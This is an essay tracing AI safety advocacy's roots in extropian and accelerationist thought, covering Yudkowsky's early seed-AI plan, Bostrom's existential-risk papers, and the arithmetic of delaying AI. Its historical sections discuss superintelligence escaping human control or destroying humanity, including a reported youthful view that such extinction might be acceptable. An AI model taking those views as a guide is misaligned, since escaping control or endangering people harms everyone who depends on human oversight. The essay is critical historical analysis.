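# AI safety advocacy's history with techno-optimism and accelerationism, as critics and defenders tell it

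## The dispute and the groups involved

AI safety advocates are people and groups who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that this should change how, or whether, anyone builds it. Most are concerned about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Most expect it to come from superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several of the first people to make this argument had earlier hoped to build superintelligence as soon as they could, and some of their allies later funded or founded companies that are now trying to build it. People who tell this history agree on these facts but draw conclusions from them that seem incompatible.

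Accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, count AI safety advocates among the enemies of technology. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) listed "existential risk" first among the names for what he regards as a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life", along with sustainability, tech ethics and risk management. From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress*, an essay from the same side, presents people who worry about AI as heirs of the nuclear "Doomers", whose promised guardrails became a de facto ban lasting fifty years.

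Critics on the left tell nearly the opposite story. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who now writes against the movement, told Religion News Service in *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) that the split between those who fear AI and those who want it faster is a vicious family dispute among people "who share most everything else". On this account, the advocates are technological utopians in disguise. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres calls many of them "techno-cautious", meaning that they want to be very sure AI will lead to a techno-utopia before anyone goes ahead with it. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, quotes Torres's conclusion that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

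Many of the accused accept half of each charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to work on superintelligence, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, with a website of answers to readers. In one answer, *Are you just pessimistic?*, they describe themselves as much more "gung-ho" than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotech and much else, with superintelligence as the "special case". The podcast episode *The AI Doomers* introduces such people similarly, as idealistic techno-optimists who came to fear one thing. The description is flattering, and Yudkowsky and Soares wrote theirs for readers they hoped to persuade, so it is good evidence of what they think now but rather poor evidence of what anyone thought in the 1990s.

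### Who the groups are

The extropians are the oldest group in this history. They leaned libertarian and were transhumanists, people who hold that technology should extend human life and abilities beyond their present limits. Their movement dates from about 1988, when Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*, and it made optimism one of its stated principles. Its mailing list introduced many people to the singularity, a supposed point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast to predict. Torres, interviewed in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), describes two supposed outcomes: either superintelligence helps humans become immortal and rich beyond need, or it escapes their control and perhaps destroys them.

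In the stricter sense, a singularitarian works to bring about the singularity, ideally a safe one. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan uses the word more loosely, for anyone who believes that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. The looser sense includes far more people, some of whom dread that outcome.

The rationalist community grew around Yudkowsky's writing and the site LessWrong, which he founded in 2009. Its members try to form truer beliefs and make better decisions, and AI risk has been one of their main interests from the start. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good. Their movement, effective altruism (EA), began with global poverty, and part of it now funds AI safety, which is why the Trump administration has recently begun attacking EA by name. Many effective altruists are also longtermists,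 who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Rationalists and effective altruists overlap heavily, and outsiders often treat them as one group. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions from September 2026, classes Yudkowsky as an effective altruist. It then distinguishes effective altruists, who provide money, from "safetyists," who do research and campaign. By that distinction Yudkowsky would be a safetyist, because he writes and campaigns.

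Other advocates came to the worry late, from academic computer science. Geoffrey Hinton did pioneering work on deep learning, the method behind current AI, and worked at Google before he began warning publicly about AI. Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for that work. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook. None of them needed the extropians to learn about AI, and an account of what happened to extropian hopes does not explain why they changed their minds.

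Accelerationism is the view that technological or capitalist change should speed up, and it has had several incompatible versions. Blaze Media recounts an early split over where that change should lead, in which left-wing accelerationists hoped for some form of Marx's postcapitalist utopia, while the philosopher Nick Land had no interest in left-wing politics. Silicon Valley's version, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began online in 2022 and wants AI developed as fast as possible. Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that starts with two pseudonymous e/acc accounts and also includes Adam Smith and Land. Accelerationists supplied the words "doomer" and "decel" (short for decelerationist) for people who expect catastrophe from AI or want it slowed. Both words are insults, though some of the people they target have adopted "doomer".

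Other critics reject both camps. Researchers in AI ethics, including Gebru, argue that AI is already doing harm through biased systems, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and that talk of extinction distracts from it. In 2023, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they treat as one bundle. Andreessen's Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" for a while, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Ethan Zuckerman uses the term in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, where he argues in part that the dispute between two powerful worldviews crowds out questions about whom AI systems include and exclude. An essay from the Social Science Research Council goes further and describes the prophecies of doom as an expression of ancient anxieties, of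 little use in making policy. Another group sees AI as a powerful but normal technology and rejects both the utopian and the apocalyptic stories.

Opposition to fast AI development now extends well beyond all of these circles. Texas Public Radio reported that in September 2026 the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders, neither of whom has an extropian past, called for restrictions at the same Washington conference. Sanders asked for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

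### Four claims in one story

People who tell this history are usually arguing for a conclusion, and they tend to conflate four claims that need different evidence.

The biographical claim is that the early advocates were optimists. The best evidence on this is dated writing from the time, such as essays, mailing-list posts and the founding documents of organisations. Later recollections are weaker evidence because a story of conversion can serve both sides. An advocate who once longed for superintelligence can present the later fear as reluctant and hard-won, and a critic can present the same person as still a utopian. The claim also has to be assessed separately for each person, because what Yudkowsky believed as a young man doesn't show what Hinton believed.

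The claim that the advocates sped up AI is much harder to establish than it looks. Grant records, introductions and founders' testimony can show that a worried donor helped a laboratory, but not how much difference the help made, which depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the donor funds a laboratory in 2012 and its staff make a discovery in 2016. If another investor would have stepped in six months later, the donor brought the discovery forward by about six months. If nobody else would have paid, the donor could have brought it forward by many years. The useful evidence is therefore about who else had the money, the researchers and the idea at the same time. A fair estimate would also subtract any delay the advocates caused. Their intentions are irrelevant to the estimate, since people who dread AI can still speed it up.

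Testing the predictive claim, that the advocates' forecasts were good (or poor), requires comparing all of their dated forecasts, not just a selection, with what happened. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that superintelligence, if anyone builds it on the current path, will very probably kill everyone. Nobody can score this forecast, the most important one, because no one has built superintelligence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that such forecasts can't be tested, as their title, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, indicates. They founded the company Mechanize, and they say critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. Many nearer forecasts remain, about when abilities would arrive, by what methods, and how the systems would behave. A single grade for "the doomers" would be misleading, because a forecaster could do well on the pace of AI and badly on its dangers, or the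 reverse.

The last claim, about organisation, is that the same people fund all of this and that it is one movement. The funding and personnel can be checked in accounts, grant databases and lists of board members and employees. Texas Public Radio gives the example of Holden Karnofsky, who founded Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work. He now works at the AI company Anthropic and is married to one of its co-founders. Such ties are evidence of a network, but they show very little about shared doctrine, which depends on what people believe. Barnett and colleagues would have liked a single text to rebut, but they found none that unified the AI safety community, only a central figure in Yudkowsky. Brennan points out that effective altruists quite often accept the case for worrying about AI without accepting transhumanism.

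Critics most often slip from biography to prediction by arguing that these people once dreamed of a utopia built by machines, so their prediction of catastrophe is the same dream in reverse. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the arguments matter, "not someone's bias toward optimism or pessimism". This is logically right, but it is also a little convenient for people whose central forecast nobody can yet test, because a reader who cannot check an argument has some reason to ask about the record of whoever is making it. The relevant record, though, is their forecasting record, and youthful enthusiasm is at best a small part of that.

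### What "optimist" can mean

The biographical claim has a further problem, which is that "optimist" can refer to at least three attitudes.

Techno-optimism ordinarily means the view that technological progress is, on the whole, the main source of human welfare and that people should encourage it. Andreessen states a stronger form, that there is no material problem which more technology cannot solve. The weaker form is a judgement about technology on average, so little follows from it about any one case. Slow Boring's *The techno-optimist's fallacy* illustrates this from a sympathetic position. It agrees that Western societies took a wrong turn when they regulated nuclear power until it was uneconomic, but still insists that fission can be pretty dangerous. On technology in general, Andreessen is surprisingly close to the writers he would call enemies. He calls the precautionary principle,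 roughly the rule that a new technology must be shown safe before anyone uses it, "deeply immoral". In If Anyone Builds It's *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, Yudkowsky and Soares also deny advocating it, and address their "fellow technophiles".

Optimism about AI is the expectation that AI in particular will turn out well for people. It can depend on which AI is meant and how it is built. Yudkowsky and Soares are about as pessimistic as anyone about superintelligence built on the current path, yet they think humanity should build one someday, after learning a great deal more. *Conflicted on AI Politics* is by an effective altruist who quit a job to work on one of AI's dangers. The writer is optimistic about much of today's AI and finds most of the popular complaints about it unconvincing, including those about energy, water and art, but is frightened of some of what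 could follow.

Wanting AI sooner is a preference about timing. Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and he argues for it from optimism: AI will save lives, so any delay causes deaths, which he calls a form of murder. This argument requires more confidence that AI will go well than it seems to. About sixty million people die each year. If AI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would lead to sixty million deaths, or three-quarters of one per cent of the roughly eight billion people alive. Counting only people now living, the delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who gives AI a 95 per cent chance of going well is an optimist by most standards, but could still want to wait a year if that would remove even a fifth of the remaining danger.

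People's views of technology in general may not match what they expect from AI or how quickly they want it built, as three invented people show. Ines designs nuclear reactors and thinks technology is the best thing that ever happened to humanity, but she expects superintelligence to end in disaster and wants nobody to build it in her lifetime. Marek believes that industrial technology, including cars and pesticides, has made life worse on balance. He expects AI to be the exception because it could help repair the damage, but he is in no hurry for it because he wants people to have time to change trades. Ruth, who works in a defence ministry, doubts that technology has made people happier and expects AI to make wars worse. She still presses her government to build it quickly because she is sure that a rival state will otherwise have it first.

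Ines holds roughly the position that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for themselves. The policy that suits her is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Brennan credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the underlying idea that some technologies carry an outsized risk and should wait. Andreessen's charge doesn't fit Ines, because she can refuse to hurry one technology without being hostile to all of them. Torres's charge comes closer, since Ines may well hope for the same distant future as the accelerationists, and someone who rejects that future altogether has grounds for counting her as one of them. But she and the accelerationists give opposite advice to a government deciding whether to permit a more powerful AI next year.

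Another use of the word "optimism" causes much of the confusion. In West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026), a blogger hostile to the whole culture describes its optimism as a belief that technological change will be big and soon, whether wonderful or catastrophic. On this reading, the "doomsters" are an outgrowth of techno-optimism and their fight with its believers is sectarian. The observation is fair, because both camps expect AI to become extremely powerful before long and the "normal technology" school does not. But this definition also counts people who expect AI to kill them within ten years as optimists, which makes it trivially true that the early advocates were optimists.

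## 1988–2000: hoping to bring superintelligence sooner

The extropians defined optimism as more than a belief that big changes are coming. Max More, the philosopher who co-founded *Extropy*, wrote the movement's creed in numbered versions. In July 1996 he posted one to the extropian mailing list for newer subscribers who might not have read it. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) lists five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last is roughly a preference for markets and voluntary cooperation over central planning.

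More contrasted dynamic optimism with both pessimism and faith. In his account, people with faith wait for God, the state or extraterrestrials to give them a better future, while dynamic optimists expect to improve life by their own efforts, and this expectation is supposed to motivate them. Dynamic optimism is largely a rule of conduct (dismissing gloom, looking for solutions, not whining about what can't be avoided), but it is also a forecast, because More projected continuing progress from rising living standards and accelerating science. The rule is somewhat in tension with the forecast, since people who have promised not to let problems dominate their thinking may be slow to notice a problem that should. More did ask extropians to re-examine their beliefs and learn from error, which offers some protection against this.

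More accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of making irresponsible doomsday predictions, and he told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that eco-activists exaggerate visions of doom for their own purposes. He proposed privatising the air to reduce pollution. Yet he also favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", so long as caution didn't stifle progress. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) was milder. It renamed the third principle "practical optimism", left the attack on doomsday predictions out of its remarks on the environment, and added that extropians do not pursue technological advance for its own sake.

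AI was not central to any of this. In 1996 More listed it among more than a dozen technologies, including life extension and migration into space, and mentioned the singularity only as something that "some of us" foresaw. Extropianism was also a way of life. The Observer (1995) reported that it had T-shirts, a special handshake and the greeting "Upward and Outward!" Max More had changed his name from Max O'Connor.

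The mailing list mattered more to the later history than the creed. Its members included Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the cryptographer Hal Finney. Membership is weak evidence of what any of them believed, because people on the list argued constantly and More wrote that extropians shared the principles "to various degrees".

### What Yudkowsky wanted built

In November 1996, Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced his essay "Staring Into The Singularity" to the list in a post headed *Sites* (1996). He thought it would interest "all humans on the planet Earth". By his summary, the essay explained that beings smarter than humans are utterly incomprehensible to us, so discussing life after the singularity is futile. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

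In a later post, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he traced the essay to a library copy of Vernor Vinge's *True Names*. He wrote that when he read a sentence there about history reaching a point where "extrapolation breaks down", he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. The 1996 announcement supports this recollection.

The extropian Mark Plus coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed the term in *The Singularitarian Principles* to people who work to bring a singularity about. The surviving text is dated 1 January 2000 but includes revisions from April 2001, after his views had begun to shift, so some sentences may not reflect what he thought at the earlier date.

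Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set out concrete steps for building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a human but able to redesign itself. Each improved version would make a better redesign until the program passed human ability. He thought this was too large a job for one team. Volunteers would write the core architecture as open-source software, and companies would first use it for the mundane task of helping programmers find errors and write code more cheaply. He noted that information technology then made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so he expected cheaper software to be profitable enough to create an AI industry, whose improvements would be added to the core. Finally, his group would run the finished seed AI on rented supercomputers.

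He wanted this done by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He set this deadline because he guessed that, without intervention, nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) would arrive around 2010 and AI only around 2020. He feared nanotechnology because he expected states to rush its military uses, and his projection of a future without intervention ended "with the world being destroyed by nanotechnological weapons". He thought a superintelligence that arrived first could prevent that. He also sketched what to do if nanotechnology came first, including survival stations in space and a store of AI research in Australia to outlast a nuclear war.

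The plan's politics were very different from Yudkowsky's later views. He wanted "no interference from politicians", and supercomputer vendors who would either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" to it. He thought his group should be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if they passed, and that an inconvenient enough law might force the open-source project to move to Australia or China.

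He opposed restrictions even on nanotechnology, which he feared, and compared steering the future by suppressing technologies to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". He argued that banning nanotechnology in the democracies would leave it to rogue states and terrorists. It would also set a precedent, he thought, because a legislator persuaded to pass a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would soon want a bill that covered AI as well. Transhumanists also disagreed about which technology would save the world and which would destroy it, and he argued that they would all lose if each faction tried to suppress the other's favourite.

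### Why he expected it to be good

Yudkowsky recalled in the *Principles* that he had once been sure "that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He reasoned that a Neanderthal could not have followed the moral arguments that people now find convincing, and that he himself would have got everything wrong without what he had learned in the previous five years. Presumably there were still arguments that no human had found, and a greater mind would find them. The meaning of life could therefore be "interim", because people who didn't know what was ultimately worth doing should build something that could work it out. In the *Plan*, the seed AI improves itself until "it can decide what to do next", so nobody has to give it the right goals in advance.

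Yudkowsky did not assume that a good outcome would be good for people. He hoped for what he called Apotheosis, endless life and growth for every human being, but admitted that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of humanity and might break people up for spare atoms. If they did, he wrote, perhaps they would be right and humans who understood the issues would agree. Even if everyone knew that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity, he thought this "Shiva-Singularity" might still be a goal worth sharing, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age. Few people would call this optimism about AI in the ordinary sense, since he was confident in the machine's judgement but much less sure that anybody would survive it.

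The argument has a gap, because knowing what is right doesn't necessarily make one want to do it. A barrister can see that a client is guilty and still argue for acquittal. Even if moral truths exist and a superintelligence would discover them, something in its design has to make it care about them.

In 1998, commenting on Vinge's idea of the singularity, Bostrom already treated a superintelligence's goals as something people had to get right. He called it a mistake to think that a sufficiently intelligent being would revolt and adopt some worthy goal. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into park benches, and found it implausible only that someone would choose to build it. He also objected to the claim that life after the singularity is unknowable, since anyone who really believed it would have no reason to prefer one way of getting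 there to another. He was still hopeful, because he expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky's *Plan* called for a nonprofit "Singularity Institute", and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the best-known organisations to warn against superintelligence, but in the *Plan* Yudkowsky wanted it to get one built. The institute would pay for the first prototype, support the open-source volunteers, fund the final seed-AI project and coordinate the rest. He thought about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep the work going for three years. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually provide most of the money, as the investor Peter Thiel later did for a time.

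After the Institute was founded, its strategy changed but its aim did not. In notes added to the *Plan*, Yudkowsky explained that a better understanding of seed AI might make the industry unnecessary, and that a private research team would now design the program without open-sourcing it. He has since remarked on his website that "Singularity" had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began, and that the kind he works on has little to do with Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. That is a fair point about the name, but the Institute's founding purpose is still clear.

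### The argument from 150,000 deaths a day

Yudkowsky gave two arguments for speed, and the simpler one has lasted longer. About 150,000 people die each day. If superintelligence would end death, each day of delay means that many deaths, or about 55 million a year. He also said that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to live until the singularity. Andreessen's later claim that delaying AI is a form of murder has the same structure.

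The appeal of this argument to a young programmer is easy to understand. By this reasoning, someone who brings forward the arrival of superintelligence by one hour saves about 6,250 people, more than most doctors save in a career, so hardly any other work looks worthwhile by comparison.

The sum needs several premises, and they are not equally safe:

- Superintelligence has to be possible, and it has to be able to end nearly all death, including death from accidents, violence and poverty.
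- The benefit has to reach everyone. If it only ever reached a third of humanity, a year's delay would cost about 18 million lives.
- Work done now has to bring the date forward, compared with what would have happened without it.
- The extra time must not make a good outcome more likely.

The argument depends mostly on the last premise, because the calculation is as easy to reverse as Andreessen's. With about six billion people alive in 2000, a year's delay would have saved more lives than were lost by waiting, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Yudkowsky answered that delay "would not alter the fundamental options facing the human species". That is nearly true if a superintelligence works out its own values, because its makers then have nothing to do with the extra time, but it is false if they have to get its goals right. His argument for speed therefore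 depended on his belief about machine ethics.

His other argument, which he considered stronger, was about survival. He wrote that someone will eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people can only choose which comes first. If each year without superintelligence added two percentage points to the chance that nanotechnology would kill everyone, a year's delay would kill 120 million people on average, before counting any of the 55 million. Both arguments would then favour haste. This one is respectable if nanotechnology is close and AI is the safer of the two, but he supported the first claim with little more than a guess and the second with the belief that intelligence "can have conscience".

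### Warnings at the time

Everyone in this circle had heard that technology might destroy humanity. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous, also warned about its dangers, and More put it on the extropians' reading list. Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnological war came partly from discussions on the extropians' mailing list.

Vinge, whose fiction had inspired Yudkowsky's choice of vocation, treated human survival as an open question. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, he predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He then asked whether such progress was avoidable and, if not, whether events could "be guided so that we may survive". Yudkowsky took the concept from Vinge, but his enthusiasm for it didn't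 come from this essay.

The sharpest warning came from an outsider, Bill Joy, who was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems. A 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected humans to merge with robots, had unsettled him. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products can copy themselves, so "one bot can become many". He added that they might require only knowledge, not the rare materials and protected information needed for nuclear weapons, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Joy insisted that he was no Luddite. He called for relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

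Before most of the extropian list had read Joy's article, one member, M. E. Smith, predicted that many on the list would disagree with it because Joy thought that the end of humanity could and should be prevented. Smith also saw a parallel with Drexler's "engines of destruction". *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a reply to Smith, began by distinguishing the end of "humanity as we know it" from human extinction. The distinction was essential to transhumanists, who hoped that people would turn into something else rather than die.

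Max More answered Bill Joy in May with Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), and advertised the essay to the press. He argued that relinquishment could not work because six billion people would never agree to forgo the technology's benefits, governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and a partial ban would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to malicious ones. Joy had in effect supplied the best support for this himself, because a technology that needs only knowledge is much harder to ban than one that needs uranium. The nuclear comparison helps More less than he supposed. Governments had not stopped the bomb's spread, but they had slowed it considerably, and only about eight states had the bomb fifty-five years after Hiroshima.

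More also called relinquishment unethical. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time, and argued that giving up the technologies that might end it would be complicity. This is the deaths-per-day argument, though he didn't calculate the deaths. He went further than the argument requires, writing that relinquishment would not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival. He found mere survival inadequate, so evidence about risk could not have settled this part of his disagreement with Joy.

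More did concede, however, that "runaway" superintelligence was a danger. He wanted more thought about how to limit it, though he observed that AI seemed further away with every advance towards it. He accepted that developers might voluntarily give up some inherently dangerous methods where safer ones existed, and he praised Drexler's proposal for nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient. He generally wanted to speed up the technologies' development in open societies while building defences against them.

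### Who was an accelerationist

Yudkowsky was an accelerationist in these years, if the word means someone who wants AI sooner. He said so repeatedly, planned an organisation for the purpose and was prepared to evade the law. Critics who bring this up are not exaggerating, but they tend to leave out that he was already predicting catastrophe. He expected nanotechnology to destroy the world and AI to save it, so the familiar story that he began as an optimist and later became a pessimist is wrong about how he began. He also proposed speeding up uses of AI that would stabilise the economy, such as education, but not those that would cause mass unemployment. This is close to differential technological development, except that he refused to use the law to restrain anyone.

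Max More wanted technology in general to advance faster and had no project to build superintelligence. The label describes his politics, but his views are poor evidence about AI safety advocates, since he was replying to Bill Joy, the closest thing to one in 2000. Joy, who asked for research to stop, came from the computer industry and was an outsider to the extropians' debates. Nick Bostrom shared the hopes of the extropians' mailing list but not Eliezer Yudkowsky's trust in a superintelligence's goals.

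## 2000–2010: from speed to safety

Yudkowsky began to lose his trust in a superintelligence's goals within a year of founding the Singularity Institute. In spring 2001, he sent the extropians' mailing list an "open commentary" version of a long document on how to build a benevolent AI, so that people he knew could criticise it before the official launch (Yudkowsky 2001). The book, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), separates the usual aim of AI research, creating a mind at least equal to a human one, from the question of whether that mind would do the world any good. In the introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), Yudkowsky called an AI "Friendly", with a capital F, if its actions are on the whole good for humanity.

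His *Plan to Singularity* had left that question to the machine, which would improve itself until it could decide what to do next. Now he wanted its designers to answer part of the question in advance. According to the Alignment Forum's page *Creating Friendly AI*, the book is about the architecture of a goal system rather than the content of the goals or the workings of the intelligence. The book also covers how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's, and how far those differences depend on design decisions.

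This barely changed what he did, though it was a large change in what he believed. Friendliness became one more thing to get right on the way to the singularity, which he still wanted to reach quickly.

### The premise he gave up

Yudkowsky explained his change of mind in September 2008, in a series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with Robin Hanson. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he reconstructed his 1997 argument. If life has no meaning, he had reasoned, every outcome is worth zero and no action is better than any other, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. People should therefore act as though life has a meaning, even if they don't know what it is. Philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years, so finding it was probably a job for a superintelligence. He took the objection that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity to mean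 either that extinction would be right or that nothing is right, in which case building one was not wrong.

The argument is that either morality binds every mind or there is no morality at all. This leaves out the possibility of a mind that fully understands human standards without sharing them. By 2008 Yudkowsky thought he had treated "should" as pure compulsion, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel an arbitrary mind was what people mean by "right".

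His case for speed depended on this premise, but he kept pushing ahead after giving it up in 2001. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), which he posted eleven days after the reconstruction, dates the decisive moment to late 2002. He had been working on the theory of optimisation, roughly how a process steers the world towards some outcomes and away from others, when he looked back at his 1997 designs and saw what they would have done if anyone had made them work. Until then, he wrote, he had accepted that nanotechnology could kill everyone but had thought of the singularity as indestructible. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he hadn't felt that he could fail at it. He now understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his reasons for taking the risk.

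Yudkowsky drew a rule from this: he would not go ahead until he knew positively that it was safe. The rule was much stricter than the belief that an AI's goals need to be designed. Someone who believes only that can still race a less careful rival, and Yudkowsky recalled having argued for doing so. Under the rule, he had to stop and tell other AI researchers that he was not ready to write code, which he said lowered his status among them.

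He wrote this account six years after the later event and eleven after the earlier argument, so its reliability is open to question. He warned that he didn't trust his own reconstruction, and he declined to reread his old writings because it was too painful. The surviving documents from 1996 to 2000 support his account of what he had believed, but they can't confirm why he stopped believing it. His two posts differ slightly on the reason. In the earlier one, he wrote that his "ultimate flaw" was a lack of rigour and not technophilia. In the later one, he described himself as "raised in technophilia" and said that this was what finally broke. Both may be true, since loose standards let an enthusiasm go unexamined, but he concedes more to his critics in the later post.

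A reader commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* found a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research into enhancing human intelligence. He thought it needed at least $100 million a year, which nobody was offering, and meanwhile "Moore's Law goes on ticking". The reader couldn't tell whether the message came before or after Yudkowsky's realisation. Either way, Yudkowsky was still giving the shortage of time as a reason to keep working on AI close to the turning point.

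In 2008 he said he still intended to build a general AI, but couldn't yet and was working on what he didn't know. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) explains why he thought the unknown part was hard. For instance, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He thought wiping out humanity was easier, because a programmer could do it by combining a few working self-improving parts without understanding why they worked. He proposed an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. This kept part of his teenage idea, since the machine would still work out what was worth doing, but it would now have to do so from human wishes.

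### Bostrom's route

Bostrom had already dismissed the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being would adopt worthy goals. After 2000 he added a way of comparing dangers. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he sorted the possible disasters into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". Sudden extinction is a bang. A badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and pursues its mistaken goals could produce a shriek, in which humanity reaches a posthuman future but a poor one. He thought it misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and complained that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risk. He thanked Bill Joy, among others, for discussions.

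Bostrom used the term "crunch" for an existential disaster in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. His examples include a world government that permanently ends technological progress. A permanent halt was therefore an existential disaster by definition, and he wrote that without technology humanity would have no chance of avoiding such disasters.

The same paper introduced differential technological development. Bostrom doubted that bans could be fully enforced, at least for profitable technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-depleting chemicals, but a single violation of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over how fast and in what order technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. He therefore argued that people should try to develop vaccines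 before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology before many states and groups could attack with it.

He then put superintelligence on the list of technologies to speed up. He argued that its dangers would have to be faced eventually, and that getting it early would help with other dangers by shortening the period in which destructive nanotechnology existed without defences against it. Getting nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had made the same argument about order in the *Plan*. The idea that advocates now cite for slowing AI down was originally used partly to argue for speeding it up.

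In other respects, Bostrom had already moved a long way from the extropians. He wanted international regulation of nanotechnology with thorough monitoring, and would have accepted a pre-emptive attack, as a last resort, on a state that refused to take part. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had been ready to evade regulators.

### The price of delay

Bostrom then published *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which he argued for patience, although the subtitle, "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", sounds accelerationist. The waste is all the good that a spacefaring civilisation could be doing with resources that now go unused. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) summarised the 2003 paper as showing that even very long delays can in theory be best, from an impersonal point of view, if they lower existential risk.

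The arithmetic is short. Suppose that the usable future lasts a billion years and that each of those years is equally valuable. A delay of ten million years then loses one per cent of the total. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point also gains one per cent of the total, on average. One percentage point less risk is therefore worth about ten million years of delay. (If survival is only about 50 per cent likely, the break-even delay is nearer twenty million years, because the years lost to waiting might never have come.)

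By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one part in a billion. If only the people alive in 2000 count, the delay has to lower the risk by about one percentage point, roughly ten million times as much. The difference comes entirely from counting people who don't exist yet.

This argument depends on the hope of utopia. If the usable future lasted only ten thousand years, cutting risk by one percentage point would be worth only a century of delay. The better the hoped-for future, the more delay is worth accepting to reduce the risk of losing it, so the belief that had made the extropians impatient became a reason for caution.

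The calculation supports lowering existential risk, which may or may not require delay. If waiting adds more danger from nanotechnology than it removes from AI, it is a bad idea however long the future is. Bostrom could therefore want superintelligence to arrive early, as he did in 2002, and publish *Astronomical Waste* in 2003 without contradicting himself. Someone who accepts the same arithmetic should favor delay if they believe a year's work would make AI safer by more than the year would add in other dangers. The arithmetic made the speed of progress matter very little, so the case for delay depended on how hard it is to give an AI good goals, which Yudkowsky had come to think was very hard.

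One objection is that numbers this large can justify anything. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post compared his reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The commenter asked why the same reasoning would not have delayed the water-wheel, which had some chance of leading to humanity's downfall. But a world without water-wheels also had some chance of ending badly, and nobody had any reason to think that chance was smaller. The calculation supports delay only if there is evidence that waiting lowers the risk on balance. With a break-even point of one in a billion, nobody can measure the change in risk precisely enough, so anyone who uses the calculation is relying almost entirely on judgement.

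### Counting only people now alive

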